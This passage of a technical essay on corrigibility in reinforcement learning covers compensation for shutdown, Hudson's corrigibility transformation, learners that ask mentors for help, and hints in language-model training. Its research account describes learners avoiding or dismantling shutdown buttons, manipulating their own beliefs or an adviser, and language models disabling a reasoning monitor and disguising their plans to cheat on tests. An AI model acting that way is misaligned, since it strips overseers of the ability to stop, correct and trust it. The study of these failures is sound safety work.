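This causes trouble when the equipment for the intervention needs looking after. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three requirements for a switch that changes an AI's goal: the AI should want the switch to keep working, should not want to prevent people from pressing it, and should not want to cause them to press it. Compensation meets the last two. But if pressing the switch makes no difference to the learner's expected return, the learner has no reason to keep the switch working, and would sell it for parts if that gained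 it 0.1 of reward.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* gives an example in which a small gain from avoiding shutdown determines whether people can stop a robot. The robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, and in half of those cases the error leads to a loss of 50. This lowers the expected result by 2.5, which is more than the robot can make up, because it never gains more than 2. If the robot has to obey a shutdown command and can't avoid the place where people give it, they can secure an expected result of 0.9. If it can avoid that place but receives a compensatory reward for shutting down there, the outcome depends on how the detour affects its reward. If the detour slightly lowers the reward, the robot doesn't take it, and people can still stop it. If the detour slightly raises the reward, perhaps because the robot can put the shutdown button's hardware to another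 use, it avoids the button and the expected result is negative again.

The same reasoning applies to a learner that builds a successor, since it has no reason to include a shutdown button if leaving the button out is slightly easier. Designers can respond by making the learner lose something it needs if it tampers. For example, if a robot's stop button shares wiring with the charger it uses every day, the robot can't dismantle the button without losing the charger. This protects only against the forms of tampering that the designer thought of.

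One could also set the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot would get by avoiding shutdown. This removes the motive for the detour, but shutting down is then always as good as the best alternative, so the reward function doesn't determine what the robot will do. If the robot breaks ties by deferring to a human, it defers whenever it could shut down, and there is little point in giving it any autonomy. This problem arises only when the intervention is one of the learner's own options. The ledge robot doesn't choose whether the helper catches it, and it still clearly prefers the road.

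*Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* cites an earlier post by Hudson, Soares and colleagues for a further objection, that compensation based on an AI's expectations gives it a strong incentive to manipulate its own beliefs. If the ledge robot calculates its own charge and can convince itself that a fall is worth 0, the charge drops from 30 to 10. The ledge is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 10) = 7, which is more than the road.

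A LessWrong page on *Utility indifference* attributes a related argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. The compensation for switching goals subtracts the expected value of the new goal, and the page warns readers to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". A learner that underestimates the value it will achieve under the new goal therefore receives too much compensation.

A helper can prevent the learner from manipulating the charge by setting it from estimates the learner can't change. But if the learner's beliefs differ from those estimates, it won't be indifferent to intervention. A designer therefore has to choose between a charge the learner can manipulate and one that may not make it indifferent.

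Holtman proposed another version in 2020, with a term that cancels the expected effect of a change of goal. Hudson objects that this version has much the same limitation as safe interruptibility, which needs a model of the world that leaves out the learner and the shutdown signals.

### Paying the learner as if it had refused

Hudson's own method, the corrigibility transformation, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, doesn't compensate the learner for an intervention. It changes what the learner gets paid for, in three steps:

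1. The learner gets the option to refuse any shutdown or change of goal, at no cost. In the words of Hudson's post, the "Shutdown" button becomes a "Please Shut Down" button. With each action, the learner also decides whether it will accept a request that arrives during that action.
2. The learner's discount factor becomes zero, so it cares only about its next reward. That reward is the return it could expect under the original goal if it took the action and refused all requests. It gets this reward even if it accepts.
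3. The learner gets a small bonus, δ (delta), whenever it chooses to accept.

In symbols, the reward for action a is

R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the learner accepts, and Q(s, a with refusal) if it refuses

The warehouse corridor shows how the steps work together. The table treats each route as a single action and sets δ to 1.

| Choice | Return under the original goal | Transformed reward |
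|---|---|---|
| Short path, refuse | 42 | 42 |
| Short path, accept | −29 | 43 |
| Detour to disable the switch, refuse | 38 | 38 |
| Detour to disable the switch, accept | 38 | 39 |

Under the original goal, the learner already has no reason to take the detour, because it can refuse intervention without penalty, while the detour carries a penalty of 4. The transformed reward then makes accepting slightly better than refusing, so the learner takes the short path and lets people stop it.

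The designer doesn't need to find a precise value for δ. A learner rewarded for each shutdown may try to cause one if the reward is too high. The bonus doesn't have this effect, because the learner gets it for being willing to accept a shutdown, whether or not anybody requests one. The learner still plans ahead, because the estimate Q covers the whole future, but it receives its own reward before the action takes effect. Nothing it later does to its beliefs or its goal can change that reward, which answers the objection about manipulated expectations.

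Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives the learner no reason to avoid a change of goal made through a channel the designer has approved. Until the first request to change its goal, the learner does as well by the original goal as one that pursues it directly. No other goal under which the learner accepts changes in this way does better by that measure. The proofs assume that the original goal places no value on the learner keeping its goal, and that the results of an action don't depend on which goal the learner has, apart from some chance that the goal stays the same.

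The method does not fully solve the problem of a learner taking a detour for a small reward. If dismantling the button for parts would raise a refusing learner's return by 0.1, it also raises the transformed reward by 0.1. Hudson acknowledges that a learner may disable a shutdown mechanism as a side effect of something else, and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the channel always lowers the learner's return.

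For learners that build other learners, Hudson adds a right to refuse changes to those learners as well, and a large penalty for building any that would resist correction. The designer then has to identify which actions count as creating such a learner, and nobody has a general definition.

### Tests on two grids and three language models

Hudson's first experiment extends the off-switch task. On the way to the goal, the learner crosses two squares, each of which shuts it down with 90% probability. One square sends a request through the approved channel, and the learner can refuse this request, while the other represents an unapproved shutdown that it can't refuse. Each square has a button that disables it. The designer wants the learner to disable the unapproved shutdown and accept the approved one.

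Five learners trained 64 times each. With both squares active, the transformed learner accepted the approved shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the 90% in which a request arrived. The other four accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs. These were an ordinary learner, one that received a reward of 2 for shutting down, one that received a reward of 128, and one that couldn't refuse. The learner that couldn't refuse disabled the approved square in 63% of runs, and in 80% when the other square was already off.

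The comparison partly measures how easily each learner could unlearn an earlier habit. Before the main training, all the learners practised routes on which they refused every request. The reward of 128 for a shutdown hardly changed behaviour, even though it was four times the reward for reaching the goal. A learner that had fully adapted to it would have kept stepping back onto the square until it was shut down. The transformed learner could collect its bonus on every step, which probably made accepting requests much easier to discover.

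In the second experiment, the learner earned a reward of 1 for every fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it usually triggered a request to replace the learner's policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. The designer wanted the learner to pick fruit as if nobody were watching and to accept the new policy when the request came.

The ordinary learner picked supervised fruit and refused the change about 95% of the time. The learner that couldn't refuse avoided supervised fruit almost entirely, and where fruit was plentiful its harvest of ripe fruit was also a third smaller. The transformed learner accepted the change 95% to 98% of the time, depending on how much fruit there was. A learner given a reward of 64 for accepting did so almost as often where fruit was plentiful (96%) but less often where it was scarce (74%). It also tended to ignore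 a ripe fruit next to it and look for a supervised one.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models without training them, using 64 programming problems whose tests a model could pass only by cheating. The prompt warned the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found a plan to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. Describing the transformed goal in the prompt reduced this to 1%, and reduced attempts to disguise their reasoning from 17% to almost none.

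This is weak evidence about incentives. The new prompt told the models to act as if they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so a model that followed instructions would leave it on. The new prompt also omitted the original's instruction not to get caught.

### Learning what refusal is worth

Adrià commented on Hudson's post that the method is easy to apply to learners that estimate action values, but that developers now train most models, including language models, with policy gradients. Hudson replied that a policy-gradient learner can have an extra output that estimates action values. The program samples several actions, averages their estimated values, and makes an action more likely if its value is above the average. For a language model, estimating the situation's value before and after each action would be enough. This seems workable, since many policy-gradient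 methods already train such an estimator, and Hudson's grid experiments used one.

Adrià's other main criticism is harder to answer. To estimate the return under refusal, the learner has to train for many steps in a setting where it can refuse, and this seems safe only in a simulation. Hudson suggested starting from a model that already understands the world well and argued that training outside a simulation is difficult for every method.

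A good starting model would reduce the number of refusals, but some would still be needed. Hudson writes that the learner must sometimes actually refuse during training, both to keep its estimates accurate and to learn that it can refuse. A stop button therefore has to fail occasionally, as it does in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme. The failures can be made independent, so that people can repeat an important request. If the learner refuses one request in ten, it refuses three in a row only one time in a thousand. Repeating a request helps little, however, when the first refusal could be disastrous, such as a refusal to stop at the edge of a cliff.

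Adrià also doubted that training produces learners that pursue their reward. Hudson agreed that it may not, but argued that this makes resistance less of a threat and that the transformed reward still reinforces acceptance with every action.

Hudson designed the transformation for shutdowns and changes of goal, but it could also apply to rescues. Suppose the ledge robot can decline to be caught. The ledge then earns it a reward of 1, which is the ledge's value without a catch, and the road earns it 6. With the bonus for accepting help, the robot's best choice is to take the road and accept a catch if it ever needs one.

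However, the designer would have to ignore one of Hudson's suggestions. For cases where a learner might do better by accepting intervention, Hudson proposes basing the reward on the higher of the returns with acceptance and with refusal. A catch is such a case, and the higher return for the ledge is 10, so the robot would go back to the ledge. The reward has to use the value under refusal instead, and unless the robot can learn that value in a simulation, it has to decline some catches and fall.

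## Learners that decide when to ask for help

Most of the helpers so far decide when to act, but a helper can also wait until the learner asks. The compensatory charge from the previous section would then be a mistake, because it deducts exactly what the help is worth and so leaves the learner no reason to ask. The charge should instead reflect the burden on the helper of responding, so that the learner asks whenever the help is worth more than that burden.

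### What a request is worth

A robot reaches a fork in a mountain path. One branch leads to the goal, worth 10, and the other ends in a fall, worth −20. The robot thinks the left branch is safe with probability p, which is at least 0.5. If it goes left without asking, it expects

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

If it asks a helper who always knows the answer and charges c, it gets 10 − c. The advice is therefore worth 30(1 − p), and the robot should ask when

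30(1 − p) > c

With p = 0.9, the advice is worth 3. If there is no penalty for asking, the robot asks whenever it has any doubt, since even at p = 0.999 the advice is still worth 0.03. If the penalty is 4, the robot goes left without asking and falls one time in ten. Suppose the actual burden on the helper of giving an answer is only 0.5. The high penalty then leaves the robot and the helper together 2.5 worse off per trip than if the robot had asked.

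Suppose that instead of making a single trip, the robot repeats it indefinitely with γ = 0.9, the safe branch never changes, and a fall wrecks the robot for good. If it asks once, it earns 100 − c in total. If it goes left without asking, its expected total is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88. The advice is now worth 12 instead of 3, because a wrecked robot also loses all its future trips.

Shihab and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* that a learner that is uncertain in a new situation may not need advice if every plausible estimate favours the same action. For example, a robot that can't tell whether the road is worth 6 or 8 doesn't need to ask if the ledge is worth 1, because it would take the road either way. The paper's learner therefore predicts the possible answers before it asks, works out what it would do after each one, and estimates how much it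 would gain on average. It subtracts a margin for errors in this estimate and asks only if the result is at least the price of the advice.

A limit on the number of requests also implies a penalty on requests. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) calls this penalty the shadow price of the budget and subtracts it from the learner's reward for each unit of the budget used.

Penalizing requests changes the reward, but only when the learner asks for help. Policies that never ask earn the same returns as before, so the penalty can't change which of those policies is best.

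### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Trial and error cannot work when a single mistake is permanent. Kosoy (2019) shows this in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* with two possible worlds. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 on every step, while action b leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in has to guess, and no algorithm does well in both.

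Kosoy's learner can delegate a step to an adviser, who chooses the action while the learner watches. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take one of the best long-term actions with a probability above some fixed ε.

The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the adviser would behave in it. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before taking an action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the learner takes it; otherwise, it normally delegates to the adviser. It updates its beliefs after every step and drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

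In the two-world example, an adviser in the first world would never take b, and an adviser in the second would never take a. Neither action passes the check, so the learner delegates. The adviser takes a, which rules out the second world, and the learner never has to delegate again.

Kosoy measures performance by regret, the gap between the learner's expected return and that of the best policy. The learner plans roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. When γ is close to 1, the regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) with high probability. Planning 16 times further ahead therefore multiplies the bound on regret by 8 but only doubles the typical number of delegations. Both the average loss per step and the share of steps delegated go to zero as γ approaches 1.

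The adviser can be quite bad at the task. In a task with four actions and no traps, an adviser who acts at random meets both conditions for any ε below 1/4. A learner that always delegated to this adviser would earn no more than the adviser does, but Kosoy's learner still approaches the best policy, because it needs the adviser to show which actions are safe and can work out for itself which of them are good.

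The theorem requires the true environment to be on the learner's list of hypotheses, and the designer has to tune the algorithm to γ in advance. The bounds also get worse as the list gets longer. With 100 times as many hypotheses, the bound on regret is more than 1,000 times as large.

#### A learner that expects the worst

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study an ideal learner that has an infinite list of environments and could not run on any real computer. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner starts out believing that a large negative reward, −L, is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its predicted value drops to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action.

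The learner also hands control to a mentor at random times so that it can learn from what the mentor does. The probability that it does so at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the learner eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that its own policy never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. So if the mentors never do anything dangerous, the learner avoids every danger that has a simple enough description.

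A designer can get the same effect by changing the rewards. If the learner believes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the designer can rescale the true rewards to lie between 0.99 and 1. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change how policies rank in the true environment, so it satisfies policy invariance. But it makes the learner far more cautious, because its beliefs about untried actions still cover the full range from 0 to 1. Two reward functions with the same optimal policies can therefore lead a learner to ask for help at very different times.

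### How many requests are enough

Kosoy's learner can eventually see every state because there are finitely many, but a real robot may never see exactly the same state twice. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) address this by letting the learner apply an answer about one situation to similar ones.

On each of T rounds, their learner observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Each action carries some risk of an irreparable mistake. The learner never observes this risk. Its goal is to get through all T rounds without such a mistake. A low average risk is not enough, because even at 0.1% per round, the chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one is about 1 in 22,000.

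The first theorem concerns a learner whose number of requests grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the share of rounds with a request goes to zero. Without further assumptions on the mentor's policy, the learner's chance of catastrophe can approach 1 even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the situations into many small regions, where an answer in one region gives no information about the others. The learner has to guess in most regions, and although each wrong guess carries only a small risk, the risks add up.

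The positive theorem needs two assumptions:

- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** If the learner uses the mentor's answer from another situation, the risk changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations.
- **The mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn.** The class must have a finite VC dimension, which limits how many arbitrary patterns of answers it can produce, and the situations must not cluster too heavily in any small region. Alternatively, the class can have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that works even if an adversary chooses the situations.

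Under these assumptions, the learner's total chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by an amount that goes to zero as T grows. If n numbers describe a situation, the number of requests for help grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might have, and samples one of these policies to suggest an action. The learner takes that action if the mentor has already chosen it in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks for help. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate.

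*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and no resets, where the learner must also earn a high return. Regret is measured against a separate run of the mentor from the same starting point, so a learner that falls into a trap loses reward on every later step. Both the regret and the number of requests grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

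The table shows what this means if all constants are 1.

| Numbers that describe a state (n) | Share of steps with a request, T = 1,000,000 | Increase in T that halves this share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 2 | 10% | 64 times |
| 10 | 53% | 4.2 million times |

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so under these bounds a robot that learned only this way would ask for help almost constantly. According to the paper, the bounds are barely below T when n is large, but starting from recorded data could improve them considerably.

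The algorithm uses only the mentor's answers, never the rewards, so a helper has no reward to distort. For the same reason, the theorem guarantees only that the algorithm will match the mentor, whereas Kosoy's learner can do much better than its adviser.

If no mentor is available, a learner can decline to act in unfamiliar situations. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) proves that this can work when inputs come from a fixed distribution, but not if every input is far from anything familiar, because the learner then has no safe way to explore.

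### Asking at the right moment

These theorems assume that a learner can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this assumption in CoinRun, a video game where the learner has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test levels it could be anywhere, but the learner ignored it and ran to the right. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a learner acquires a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards.

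The mentor was a second program, trained on the test levels. The learner asked the mentor for an action whenever the learner's own action probabilities were uncertain enough. In tests on 1,000 levels, this always worked better than no help, but asking just as often at random moments worked significantly better. The learner usually asked only when it reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, after it had already made its mistake. Asking when a program detected unusual patterns in the learner's internal features worked about as well as asking at random.

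To find out how much better the timing of requests could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies for asking directly on the test levels. Both did better than the mentor alone. One received the game's images and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the learner's internal features and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. The learner's features apparently did not represent the coin, probably because running to the right had always been enough, so a policy that used only those features could not base its requests on the coin.

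The learner that predicts the value of each answer also had trouble timing its requests. In one of two grid tasks, asking a language model about 80 times over 60 episodes raised its return by about 0.03 compared with never asking. A learner that always asked made about 3,400 requests and did worse than one that never asked, because the language model's mistakes overrode a policy that was improving. But a learner that made as many requests as the predicting learner, early in each episode, did equally well, so the benefit came from asking rarely and the predictions added nothing measurable. When the predicting learner used the margin for error that the theory requires, it never asked.

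Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, had more success with timing. A small language model carried out household tasks with ambiguous instructions in a text-based simulation, and a stronger model could take over for single steps. The researchers first recorded what happened with and without help at random moments. They then used these records to calculate the best policy for requesting help when success adds 1 to the reward and each request subtracts r. This policy requests help when doing so raises the chance of success by more than r times the number of requests it adds, including later ones. If the policy made more requests than allowed, they raised r and repeated the calculation, which took only minutes. Finally, they trained another model to imitate the policy.

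| When the small model gets help | Success rate | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 0 |
| On a random 10% of steps | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| When its predicted chance of success is low | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| When the calculated policy says so | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| On every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |

There were only 40 test tasks, so the advantage over random help amounts to six tasks. Asking for help when the task looked hard did no better than asking at random. Min and colleagues explain that a helped step would raise the chance of success just above the threshold, so the small model would take over, run into difficulty again, and need more help. The calculated policy avoids this because it accounts for what happens after the help ends.

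### Asking for a rescue

A learner can also ask for help after it gets stuck. A robot arm that has pushed an object off the table cannot continue until someone puts the object back. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognise such irreversible states, so that nobody has to watch the robot all the time. The learner asks for a reset when the classifier estimates that the learner has less than a 50% chance of recovering.

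The person who performs the reset also labels the robot's recent states as reversible or irreversible. This takes few labels because a stuck robot stays stuck. The program requests a label for the middle state of the recording, then repeats this with whichever half contains the change from reversible to irreversible. A recording of 25,000 steps therefore needs about 15 labels.

In simulations, the learner needed 80 resets to learn to move a mug and 124 to learn to insert a peg, or very roughly one every 25,000 steps. A simulated running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets. In the mug and peg tasks, the requests levelled off as training went on.

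The method changes the learner's reward. At every step in an irreversible state, the learner receives slightly less than the lowest reward in the task, and it values such a state as if it would stay there forever. As in Wagener and colleagues' method, a rescue therefore can't make a risky action look good.

Xie and colleagues assume that the best policy never enters an irreversible state. The penalty then lowers only the returns of policies that get stuck, so the best policy stays the best. This result depends on accurate labels. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the classifier's estimate is wrong by up to δ, the upper bound on the resulting loss is at least 20,000δ, so the guarantee is informative only if δ is below 0.005.

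A learner that first meets a new kind of dead end late in training may also fail to recognise it, and so stay stuck for a long time without asking for help.

### When the requests stop

A learner asks for help less often over time if it remembers the answers and they remain useful. The robot at the fork needs to ask only once if the safe branch never changes, but it has to ask every time if rockfalls change the safe branch before each trip and it can't read the signs. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner reuses past advice by training a model of its teacher on it. At each step, the learner can ask the teacher, consult the model or follow its own policy.

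The small language model in Min and colleagues' experiment doesn't learn from the steps the stronger model takes, so it would need just as much help on later tasks unless someone trained it further.

A learner can also keep asking when the answers no longer help. In the second grid task, asking a language model brought no measurable benefit, but the learner still made about 60 requests. A fixed budget eventually stops the requests, whether or not the learner has improved. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020), for instance, tests a version of early advising in which the learner makes the requests.

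If a helper makes mistakes, a learner has reason to limit its requests even when asking carries no penalty. If the helper at the fork is right 95% of the time and the robot simply follows the answer, the robot should stop asking once p exceeds 0.95. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier post on delegation, also notes that using an adviser already has a drawback, because the adviser's choices are not perfect.

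### Staying ignorant and influencing the adviser

In Kosoy's theorem, the learner can't choose to stay ignorant, because it updates its beliefs after every step. But if learning takes effort and help is easy to get, staying ignorant can be the better choice.

Suppose rockfalls change the safe branch before every trip. A robot that can't read the signs has p = 0.5 and an expected reward of −5 if it guesses. Learning to read them subtracts 4 from its return once. With γ = 0.9, asking on every trip subtracts 10c in total, so the robot learns only if c is above 0.4. At c = 0.3, it has a reason to keep relying on the helper instead of learning. It earns 9.7 per trip this way, but if the helper leaves, its expected reward on the next trip is −5.

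Charging the helper's true cost of 0.5 solves the problem here, but it wouldn't if learning cost 6, because asking forever would cost only 5. A price that makes good use of the helper's time can therefore still leave the robot dependent on help. A designer who plans to remove the helper could raise the price to just above 0.6 to make learning worthwhile, but a robot that is already more than 98% sure of the way would then guess instead of asking.

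Influencing the adviser is a more serious problem. Kosoy's learner treats an action as safe if the adviser might take it, so if someone tricked the adviser into a dangerous action, the learner would treat that action as safe. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the adviser avoids traps in every state, including states where the learner has influenced the adviser.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* drops part of this assumption. Its learner knows neither the environment nor the reward function and has to infer both with help from an adviser who knows them. The adviser can become "corrupt", for example if the learner manipulates a human adviser or someone tampers with the channel that carries the advice. Before that happens, the adviser has to act as if the learner would do the worst possible thing after any corruption. This leads the adviser to stay well away from corruption,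 and the learner learns the same caution from the adviser's choices.

The post describes this assumption as much too strong, because a learner may already know enough by then to notice the corruption and carry on without the adviser. Another condition is that the learner can avoid corruption for a long time without giving up much reward. A commenter pointed out that this condition means little for events that do no lasting damage. By the post's definition, a brick that hits the learner in the face on the second round can count as avoidable, even if the learner's policy is to stand still and let it.

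## Hints during the training of language models

A learner that keeps failing may be unable to request the right help. During language model training, the training program usually decides when to help. If a problem is too hard, the program adds a hint or part of a solution to the prompt. The reward is still 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model gets no hints after training, so it also has to do well without them.

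### Problems the model always fails

GRPO, which scores a group of attempts at the same problem relative to each other, gives an attempt with reward r the advantage

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

The update for each attempt is proportional to its advantage. If all the attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

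If the model succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is over 99% when p is 0.5 but only 0.8% when p is 0.001. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is a sampling problem, since the model could still improve its expected reward. When p is 0.001, however, it would take about 700 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

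Language models often fail every attempt at a problem. In *POPE* (2026), Qu, Setlur and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model solved fewer than half the problems in a standard mathematics collection, even with 32 attempts at each. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) notes that plain GRPO can improve a model on the problems it never solves only indirectly, by training on easier ones. But adding easier problems can also make a model worse at hard ones. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 hard problems, it reached a 13.6% success rate on them, compared with 2.2% when they added about 1,000 easy problems.

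### What a hinted success teaches

Suppose a model fails a problem eight times. The program adds a hint, and three of the next eight attempts are correct. The average reward is now 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The update makes the three correct attempts more likely and the five wrong ones less likely when the prompt contains both the question and the hint.

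The formula for this update doesn't include the question without the hint. The model may still get better at answering it, because the same network handles both prompts, but the reward doesn't depend on this. If the model can earn the reward by learning to use hints, training will reinforce that.

The risk depends on the hint. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, compare "try factoring the left-hand side" with a hint that writes out the factors. A model could have thought of the first itself, while the second does the key step for it. They measure hint reliance as

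ρ = average of log [ π(answer | question and hint) / π(answer | question) ]

over the correct hinted attempts. If p_h is the success rate with the hint, they prove that the success rate without it is at least

p_h × exp(−ρ)

In the example, the success rate with the hint, p_h, is 3/8. If the hint makes each correct answer 20 times as likely, the model's success rate without the hint is at least 1.9%, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts without it is at least 14%. If the hint makes each correct answer 1,000 times as likely, the guaranteed success rate without it falls to 0.04%. The bound relates the success rates with and without the hint for the same model at the same moment, so it doesn't predict the effect of an update. Training could raise the success rate with hints to 100% while the guaranteed rate without them stayed close to zero.

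Qu and colleagues produced this kind of dependence on hints by changing an instruction. Their method puts the beginning of a human-written solution in the prompt and tells the model to study it and continue. In one variant, they told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to any of the partial solution. After training, this model solved more problems with the partial solution and fewer without it.

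They explain this with a model of exploration. The partial solution takes the language model to a point from which it can find the answer, and training teaches it to finish from there. To succeed without the partial solution, it must also reach a similar point by itself. It practises reasoning from nearer the start if it goes back over the given steps, but not if it silently continues from them.

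### Reweighting hinted attempts

One correction trains the model on hinted answers as if it had produced them without the hint. Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, do this with an importance weight, which corrects for sampling from one distribution while training another. For each token (a word or part of a word), the weight is

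w = π_new(token | question, answer so far) / π_old(token | question, hint, answer so far)

The old policy generated the answer with the hint, so its probability for that answer is conditioned on the hint. The new policy's probability is computed without the hint, so the update directly changes how the model responds to the question alone.

At the start of the update, a token with a probability of 0.5 both with and without the hint has a weight of 1, while a token with a probability of 0.8 with the hint and 0.02 without it has a weight of 0.025. The update therefore mostly strengthens steps the model could have taken alone and has little effect on the step the hint supplied, which may be the one the model most needs to learn. Nath and colleagues adjust the weights further, but their theorem has the same limitation, because the extra improvement from hinted attempts is proportional to the model's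 success rate without hints and disappears if that rate is zero.

An exact correction would multiply the weights of all the tokens in an answer. For an answer of 1,000 tokens with a weight of 0.99 each, the product is about 0.00004, which would shrink the update to almost nothing. Weighting each token separately avoids this but is an approximation.

The method is also sensitive to how the weights are calculated. Training became unstable when Nath and colleagues left the hint out of both the old and new policies' probabilities. With the correct weights, training still diverged after about 50 steps, which they fixed by removing GRPO's usual limit on the ratio of these probabilities. *Beacon* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, uses the same weights.

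Liao and colleagues instead keep the hint in the prompt during both sampling and the update. They argue that sampling with a hint and then updating the model as if there had been none doesn't follow the gradient of any on-policy objective and is much less stable. This objection applies fully only when the designer leaves out the importance weights. With them, the update imperfectly approximates a valid target. Keeping the hint makes the update exact for the hinted prompt, but the improvement then has to carry over to the prompt without it.

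### Giving hints only after failure

If the program gives hints only when every plain attempt fails, the model practises alone on everything else. Nath and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model and hints written by GPT-4o. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests without hints:

| Training | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 38.4% |
| GRPO without hints | 49.3% |
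| Hints when all attempts fail | 51.0% |
| Hints when fewer than 25% succeed | 50.5% |
| Hints on every problem | 41.0% |

Giving hints on every problem removed most of the benefit of training, even though the method reweighted the hinted attempts. Giving hints after failure produced a small and uneven gain. When the model was allowed to write longer answers, it averaged 49.6% with hints and 49.3% without. A model with 32 billion parameters gained more, rising from 52.9% to 56.3%.

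Liao and colleagues have the model write its own hints from a reference solution. If all attempts fail, the model tries again with a more informative hint. By their analysis, the ideal hint raises the success rate to about 50%, because a group of attempts is then most likely to contain both successes and failures. A hint that reveals the answer makes every attempt succeed, so the advantages are zero again. *AutoScaffold* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and recommends strategies or partial hints that leave the model a substantial part of the problem to solve.

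But even in a mixed group, successes may not carry over to attempts without the hint if they depend on it too heavily. Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints. When they rewarded it only for producing mixed groups, hint reliance climbed steadily. They then multiplied its reward by a factor that falls as reliance rises, which kept reliance low and made the hints shorter and more conceptual. For one geometry problem, the old hint set up the equations, while the new one suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it. Attempts succeeded 38% of the time with the old hint and 13% with the new one, so the chance of a mixed group of eight fell from about 98% to 66%. The researchers accepted this loss because the remaining successes were more likely to carry over.

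(To keep long answers from dominating, they divide reliance by the length of the answer. The factor therefore no longer matches the one in their theorem.)

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of hints in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*. Abstract hints about the knowledge a problem requires worked best, and results got worse as the hints revealed more of the answer. Their program gives a hint for only seven of the eight new attempts, to make it less likely that all eight succeed. Hints helped most when they began after ordinary GRPO had stopped improving the model.

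Chen and colleagues got better results with hints from a stronger model than with the learner's own hints, while Liao and colleagues found the opposite. Timing may explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues' learner wrote all its hints before training, while Liao and colleagues' learner kept writing new ones as it improved.

### Shortening hints over time

A designer can also withdraw hints gradually. In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems. They put the first half of a solution in the prompt for 100 training steps, then only the first quarter for 1,900 steps. They tested the model without hints on five sets of competition problems.

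| Training | Average score without hints |
|---|---|
| None | 53.1% |
| No hints, 2,000 steps | 60.4% |
| Half the solution, 2,000 steps | 60.3% |
| Half, then a quarter, 2,000 steps | 63.3% |

Hints that always gave half the solution worked no better than no hints. Most of the improvement over the starting model came from training on hard problems, and shrinking hints added about 3 points. They also saved time, because the model trained with them had already reached 61.1% after 1,100 steps.

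A final stage without hints brought no further gain, probably because a quarter of a solution hardly helped, which made most of the earlier training close to training without hints. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 3,812 of about 26,000 problems without hints, on 3,155 with a quarter of the solution and on only 143 with half.

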